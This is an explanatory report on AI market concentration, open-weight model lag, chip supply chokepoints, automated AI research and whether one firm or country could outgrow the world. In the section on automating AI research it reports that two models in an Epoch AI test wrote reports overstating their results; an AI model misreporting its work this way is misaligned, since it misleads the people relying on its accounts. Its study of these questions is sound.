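Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The rise of eight percentage points in less than two years is substantial, although the data leave out some owners and peak speed is an imperfect guide to how useful a chip is.

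Compute owners often rent their chips to others, including direct competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI has therefore also estimated how much the five frontier developers with the most compute were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
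| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If the delay was three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38% of them. If it was six months, about 12 million were running and the five had just over half. Epoch AI concludes that their share was probably under half. Smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media probably used much of the rest.

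OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their share, however. To show how far this could go, Epoch AI assumes that the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

It reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and the figure would pass 100% in the sixth year. Well before then, the two companies could grow only about as fast as the world could make chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. The two companies' growing demand may also hurt smaller rivals, since it has probably contributed to a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026.

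Even with a combined share of 80%, the two companies would still be competitors. If each had 40%, neither could stop the other from training a new model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. Once someone releases a model that anyone can download, any company with enough chips can offer it, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. How much this protects customers depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

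Several studies have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The most recent study, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

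| Date | What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Barry |
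| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

The choice of test explains much of the difference. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model seemed about two months behind, whereas CAISI found eight. The model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, close to the 81% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has not published, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Open-weight models in general were roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks in 2026, but only four to six on public ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune their models to do well on familiar kinds of test. Some of the gap on private benchmarks may also come from faults in the set-ups of the outside hosting companies that evaluators often use to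 run open-weight models.

The lag is also shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows until the next one, so an average over several months will differ from a single day's figure. These estimates all measure the age of the closed models that open-weight models can now match, which may be a poor guide to how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but in April two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in AISI's records. The comparisons also can't include models that a company keeps to itself.

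The lag shows no clear trend. It grew from three months to four on Epoch AI's general index, while AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can also grow even when the lag in months stays constant.

The case of Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, shows how easily one result can mislead. In July its Kimi K3 model overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models while costing 40% less, and the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 later scored well behind the leading American systems in government tests of hacking skills, The Decoder reports, although CAISI's estimate relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

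Followers can catch up partly because copying an advance costs less than making it. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a tenth of the training compute, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Followers can read published research, hire people and use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If followers depend heavily on distillation, leaders might be able to slow them down by restricting access to their models, but they would also turn away customers.

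### Cheaper models and American customers

American companies have been moving to Chinese open-weight models because most office work does not need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July, Chinese open-weight models took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's low prices have raised doubts about how long American companies can charge so much for their best models.

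The savings from using open-weight models vary a lot. On hacking tasks that both models in a pair could reliably solve, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. In another pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. But when CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model of similar ability, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Mozilla, which advocates open source, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by three points on a general index, at 60% of the price.

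A company can use a Chinese model without sending money or data to China, either by running the model itself or by paying an American host. One such host, Fireworks, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues calculate is twice the volume OpenAI sold to developers in late March. When companies pay American hosts to run Chinese models, Chinese developers spread access to the technology while American companies earn much of the income.

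### Chokepoints in the supply chain

AI model makers buy from industries that are much closer to monopoly than their own. Akimitsu compares the industries using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. Four companies of equal size score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

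| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

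High-bandwidth memory feeds data to AI chips, packaging joins memory and processor, and lithography machines print the circuits. Gallium is a metal used in some chips. The gallium figure adds up countries' shares, while the others use companies' shares, so they are not strictly comparable. A country may have many competing producers, but its government can restrict all their exports at once.

This is a working paper by a single author and relies partly on estimates from market-research firms, but other evidence supports its general pattern. Korinek and Vipra also describe several chip suppliers as close to monopolists and cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Akimitsu puts one company's share of AI chips at 86%, which implies an HHI of at least 7,396. The cloud figure also seems reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about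 a quarter of AI compute, Meta about a tenth, and three other companies 36% between them, which implies an HHI of at least about 1,150 for ownership.

The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter alone, whose customers are developers shopping around for models, and it counts tokens rather than dollars. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of use on the platform in July. If their tokens sold for a tenth of the American price, they would have earned only 16% of the revenue. An index based on worldwide revenue would probably be much higher than 1,150, because so much of the money goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. A second measure in the paper, based on how many frontier models each organisation released, gives an even lower score of around 490, but it gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as ChatGPT.

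The same data look very different when grouped by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample and American ones 68, which implies an HHI of about 4,000. Akimitsu's higher figure of 5,539 for 2026 is based on only 23 models.

A supplier with a monopoly could raise prices or refuse to sell. For a minor input, refusal is the greater threat. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by 0.1%, but a factory that needs gallium and can't get any has to stop. China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium occurs wherever there is bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so other countries could build their own refineries, but that would take years.

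These monopolies do not necessarily lead to a monopoly in AI, because ASML and TSMC don't sell AI models and they profit from having many customers. Their position matters more to governments, which can use export controls to decide who gets the chips.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

China's shortage of chips is far greater than its lag in models suggests. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The current figure is less than 5% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

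Memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three times to nine. Together, these estimates put the total computing power of Nvidia's output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. A Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping export controls finds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have worse software, which is one reason Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

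Huawei's output understates the computing power available to China, since Chinese companies also buy foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on US export policy.

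Chinese developers have trained good models with relatively little compute, but they also need chips to serve hundreds of millions of people. Releasing the weights reduces this need, because foreign customers run the models on their own hardware. It doesn't provide the compute needed for a large programme of experiments, so the chip shortage may hurt these developers more if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers.

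### Monopoly or oligopoly?

An oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, looks more likely than a monopoly. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues already described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", though they also saw competition spreading beyond it. Two equal companies that split the whole market would score 5,000 on the HHI, far above the official threshold. But Anthropic's rise shows that OpenAI's early lead did not keep competitors out. Google could overtake both because it has its own chips, a comparable amount of compute and large profits from other businesses.

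Open-weight models make a lasting monopoly even harder. If they reach each new level of ability four to eight months after the leader, the leader can charge a high price for that ability for only about that long. The leader can still make a lot of money if customers always want the newest model, as many programmers seem to, but a company that only needs to summarise its invoices can wait for an open-weight model that does the job.

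This protection could fail if training became too expensive for anyone to give the resulting models away, or if governments banned open-weight releases. It could also fail if the leading developers stopped selling their best models and used them only internally, perhaps to speed up their own research. Customers could then still buy good AI at low prices from many companies, while a single developer kept a much better model for itself.

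## When AI does AI research, does the leader pull away?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that this may change once AI does most of the work of improving AI. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at that point would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

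### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that a developer's AI gets out of each chip. Suppose that it doubles every *D* months, and that a follower does everything the leader does, but *L* months later. Then

leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency = 2^(*L*/*D*)

If the leader is six months ahead, its software is twice as efficient as the follower's when efficiency doubles every six months, 8 times as efficient when it doubles every two months, and 64 times as efficient when it doubles every month.

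| Efficiency doubles every | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The leader's advantage is whatever it gained in the last *L* months, so the ratio stays constant while the pace of progress is constant, however fast, and grows only while progress is speeding up.

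Published estimates put current progress near the top of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. There are also rumours of tenfold gains a year inside the companies, which would mean a doubling every 3.6 months and make a six-month lead worth a factor of about three.

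A developer whose software is 64 times as efficient as a rival's could run 64 times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips, or fewer but better ones. But the rival could run just as many if it had 64 times as many chips, which would cancel the software lead. If the developer with better software also had more chips, its lead would multiply.

### Does each doubling bring the next one sooner?

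*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines whether progress would keep accelerating if AI could do all of AI research, from choosing the questions to testing the results, while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who find further improvements. However, researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the one before.

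Economists describe the balance between these two forces with a single number, the returns to research, or *r*. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, *r* is 1 if doubling the research effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

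*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling gave the company twice as many AI researchers, who finish 1.4 times the work in about 0.7 times the time, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, so twice as many researchers need twice as long, and progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same. This assumes that researchers can divide up the work without getting in each other's way.

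Small differences in *r* greatly change how fast software improves. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes four months, all ten take just over 13 months when *r* is 2, 40 months when *r* is 1, and 341 years when *r* is 0.5.

With *r* at 2, a follower on the same path as the leader but six months behind would finish its second doubling shortly before the end of month 13. By then the leader would have finished its eighth, making its software 64 times as efficient as the follower's. Mathematically, the leader would complete infinitely many doublings before the end of month 14, which is impossible, so something has to slow it down. If both companies reach the same limit after ten doublings, the follower gets there six months after the leader and the advantage disappears. Such a lead is very large but brief, unless the leader uses it to stop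 the follower or to gain something that lasts longer, such as factories or weapons.

Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1, because software efficiency has been growing faster than the number of human researchers in the field. If so, the first AI able to automate AI research could lead to dramatically better systems within months, even without more chips. They note that researchers need chips to run experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results, and that training each new generation of models can take months. But past improvements in algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so these delays might shrink as the software improves.

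The evidence for a high *r* is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. One source of error, which Davidson has since examined, is that many new methods help more when a developer trains with more compute. For example, a company might use 10^25 operations to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, the 2026 methods might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The lower figure matters for a software explosion because compute would hardly grow during one.

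Davidson made up these numbers to illustrate the point and expects the real effect to be small. In the example, though, the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and make the explosion fizzle out.

### Can a follower use the leader's AI?

A follower might not stay six months behind. Suppose a company uses each AI model to build the next. A rival that gets hold of the company's eighth model could use it to build a ninth without having paid for the earlier ones. The rival would have spent far less than the leader and might even overtake it. On this view, automating research helps followers too, because the leader's main research tool is also its product.

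The easiest way to get such a model is to rent it. The leader can forbid customers from using it to build competing models, but then has to work out which customers are doing so. A rival could also distil the model. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and hides part of their written reasoning to make this harder. Rivals might also steal the model or hire away the people who trained it.

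The leader could keep its best model for itself and sell weaker ones. OpenAI already has an unreleased model that is ahead of GPT-6.2, according to the loss data discussed in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). If AI researchers need many chips, the leader may also prefer to use its chips for research instead of serving customers. But withholding its best model would lose the leader sales that would help pay for the next data centre, and a rival willing to sell its own best model could take those customers.

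An automated laboratory would probably leak less as well. Few people would know its most important secrets, and a foreign agency can't plant a human spy among AI researchers that run in a data centre. The leader's AI might also be better at defending networks than the follower's AI is at breaking into them. But a single theft of the model could give the thief everything the AI researchers had put into it.

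A stolen model would also go out of date quickly. If efficiency doubles every month, a three-month-old copy is one-eighth as efficient as the leader's current model. To keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing newer models or improve the copy just as fast.

Whether the leader pulls away depends largely on whether followers copy its products with human engineers or with AI. Human engineers will need about as long to copy a new product as they do today, no matter how quickly AI invented it, and the product may be obsolete by the time they succeed. A follower with good AI could work much faster. If AI sped up copying as much as invention, *L* and *D* in the formula would shrink by the same factor and the gap would stay the same.

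### Research and copying together

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines a follower's own research with diffusion, the spread of technology from its developer to others. The paper is about agreements to pause AI development, but its model of the follower applies more widely:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its compute and capability grow.

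Gan borrows two figures from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The follower starts six months behind, and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because copying slows down as less remains to copy. Fitting both figures requires diffusion to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real country. The diffusion share is also very sensitive to the assumed lag. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the share is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

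The constant-speed version also shows what happens when the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader gains one point of capability a month and the follower is six points behind. The follower gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which closes 13.3% of the gap. It therefore moves exactly as fast as the leader. More generally, if the leader's speed is *v* and the follower's own research adds *a*, the gap settles at

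gap = (*v* − *a*) ÷ δ

The table applies this formula to a leader that becomes ten times as fast. Six points stand for one doubling of efficiency.

| Situation | Gap in points | Lag in months | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leader speeds up | 6 | 6 | 2 times |
| Follower's research and copying unchanged | 73.5 | 7.4 | about 4,900 times |
| Follower's research 10 times as fast, copying unchanged | 60 | 6 | 1,024 times |
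| Follower's research and copying both 10 times as fast | 6 | 0.6 | 2 times |
| Follower's research 10 times as fast, copying half as fast | 120 | 12 | about 1 million times |

If copying continues at its old rate, the lag hardly changes, so a fixed lag is a reasonable assumption. If copying speeds up as much as everything else, the lag falls to less than three weeks and the leader gains no extra advantage. If the leader blocks copying altogether, the gap keeps growing for as long as the leader's research is faster than the follower's. In the first two cases, these results describe where the gap eventually settles. At the original rate of copying, it takes about five months to get halfway there, so a shorter burst of progress would produce a smaller gap.

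A lead grows when AI speeds up the leader's research more than it speeds up rivals' copying. High returns to research, secrecy about the best models and good security all make this more likely. The lead shrinks when rivals can rent or steal models good enough to help them copy, or when the leader hits a limit that they have not yet reached.

After a follower catches up, its progress depends on its compute. In Gan's model, copying alone never puts the follower ahead, because once the two are level there is nothing left to copy. The follower must then rely on its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace, as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower this short of chips could use a stolen eighth model to build a ninth, but would need nearly eight times as long as the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up with a leader that had stopped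 in 4.4 months, without copying anything. The fast-follower argument therefore works much better for the leading American companies, which have broadly similar amounts of compute, than for Chinese developers with far fewer chips.

Governments could lengthen a lead by restricting the follower's chips or its access to the leader's algorithms. In Gan's scenario, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which the leader's algorithms spread to the follower raises it to 14.9.

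### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the most useful warning sign of a rapid jump in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI companies can measure this internally, while outsiders have only much less reliable clues.

One such clue appeared in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of 13 models from OpenAI's internal record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

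AI-run research might explain the acceleration, but so might a backlog of human work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession with compute it hadn't previously been able to use well. If gw is right, the acceleration should end once the company has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

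The loss also doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds a similar pattern among open-weight reasoning models, whose scores rise about half as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models even when the loss stays the same.

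Measures of general capability show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds no acceleration in one of its four measures, perhaps because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

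*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog thread begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale training in reasoning. If so, OpenAI had a powerful new method more than a year before Anthropic, and Anthropic still caught up. OpenAI's lead did not compound, at least while humans did most of the research.

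There is better evidence that AI speeds up routine research work. METR's *Notes* (2026) summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

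Inventing new methods has proved harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of how inventive they are.

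Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could do that much computing in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. A follower that learned Anthropic's methods could therefore carry out the final training run. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding new algorithms takes many experiments. A leader with far more chips can therefore keep finding better algorithms even if rivals learn its earlier ones.

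### From better models to real advantages

Even a large lead in the laboratory might take years to matter outside it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before a better model changes how it treats patients. If most organisations need several years to make such changes, rivals will have time to catch up with a developer that is six months ahead.

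An AI company needs much less cooperation from outsiders to use AI in its own research, so the leader could still pull further ahead in research while the rest of the world adapted slowly. However, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and AI research includes both. A program can quickly measure whether new code runs faster, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. If checkable tasks made up half of the work, an AI that did them instantly could at most double the pace of research. Efficiency would then double every three months instead of every six, and a six-month lead would mean a fourfold advantage instead of a twofold one.

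## Could one country come to dominate all others?

A lead in AI would threaten other countries mainly if it made the leading country far richer than the rest or able to defeat them in war. Davidson explores the first possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. A country that outgrew all others could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

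### Growth that keeps speeding up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. As long as they all grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay constant. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and still would be if both doubled.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. At present a country can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers, because people take about 20 years to grow up. If the workers are chips and robots, the country can buy more of them. They produce more output, which buys still more workers, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this "superexponential" growth with the formula

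*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting output, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets how strongly output affects growth. The economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output. If *k* is 0.01, an economy with an output of 2 starts out growing at 2% a year, and one with an output of 1 starts out at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's growth rate |
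|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

In year 50 the larger economy would become infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then. The smaller economy follows the same path, always 50 years behind, but the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller grows faster and faster, just as a fixed lag in software becomes a growing gap when progress accelerates.

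Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. He estimates that economies would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. He thinks the limits of technology might allow them to double in weeks. The formula is only a sketch, and it leaves out trade and copying. RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated rival economies in more detail.

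### Half of the world's output

Countries that trade can use one another's machines and inventions, so they grow more like a single economy, and the largest trading bloc pulls ahead rather than the largest country. Suppose the leader has an output of 2 and all other countries have a combined output of 6, which is roughly America's position today. If the others trade among themselves and the leader trades with no one, the others start out growing at 6% a year and the leader at 2%. By year 16, their combined output is 51 times the leader's. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, or have allies who bring its bloc above half.

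Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI might come to dominate all others. He suggests that a rise like Britain's, which he puts at eightfold, would give the United States about 70% of world output. He would get roughly that figure by multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output, now about 1 to 3, by eight, which gives 8 to 3, or 73%. Britain's rise between 1700 and 1870 was threefold, and the same increase would bring the ratio to 3 to 3, giving the United States half of world output.

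A bloc of countries is a more realistic candidate for dominance than any single country, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China could also become dominant if building superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading tomorrow, it would have to rediscover everything ASML knows about printing chips. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt every country and need not last. If the break cut every country's output to a third, a country that had more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leading country could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually. And if its economy came to double every week, lasting dominance would be well worth a few weeks of slower growth.

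This reply depends on growth already being extremely fast. An economy that has lost two-thirds of its output needs about 1.6 doublings to recover. That takes 11 days if it doubles every week, but more than three years if it doubles every two years. The damage might also fall unevenly. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost only half of theirs, the leader would lose its majority, and the two sides would have equal output.

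### Copying the leader

Davidson finds it hardest to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per answer. Davidson thinks that even this graph made it much easier for others to build something similar. Physical products would be even harder to protect, because a foreign buyer could take a robot apart.

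The leader could refuse to sell its products abroad, but it would give up a lot of money. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI showing German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. If several American companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. In any case, the robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

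To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making such deals, even though they might lose customers to Chinese competitors. It would also have to shut out friendly democracies. Davidson doubts that the United States is currently coordinated enough to do this. A small group that had seized the government might be coordinated enough. So might an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended today's export controls on AI chips.

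In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that copying would hardly matter, because human spies and engineers would be too slow. If one country advanced 100 times as fast as normal, it would make as much progress in six months as everyone else would in 50 years. Kokotajlo thought even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

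Davidson answered that foreign engineers would have AI too, but he then accepted that a six-month lead might be enough if the followers had much worse AI. Kokotajlo considered the case of Israel and admitted that the United States, with more than ten times as much compute, would soon catch up with it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagreed about how quickly the leader could build up its machinery. When the burst of progress in software ends, followers will get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If the leader already owns more than half of the world's useful machinery by then, it can cut the others off and keep outgrowing them. Kokotajlo thinks this could happen within about six months. Davidson is unsure whether machinery could double every three months so soon. He had earlier guessed that doubling would take about a year, but has since become more open to faster growth.

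Whether a single company could outgrow the world depends on the same uncertainty. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's machinery doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubles every year, the company needs almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and it would have to keep its monopoly and hold off its own government throughout. Davidson calls a company outgrowing the world plausible but unlikely.

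The last objection Davidson considers is that people might refuse to join a bloc if they expect a smaller bloc to exclude them later. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of world output. Any 51 of them could band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson replies that people might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that makes a later split unlikely, or use AI to make promises they can't break. A single country is less likely to split because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away, but this doesn't protect citizens from the government itself.

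Davidson concludes that the leading country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that outgrows authoritarian countries. Such a bloc might contain dozens of independent governments, so its victory would not by itself be a winner-take-all outcome.

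### Resources in space

An economic lead could still disappear once the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. To prevent this, the leader could use its lead to claim resources in space, which others could not copy as they could its technology. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Davidson suggests that a country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after its technological lead had gone. *How to make the future better* warns that a company could do the same.

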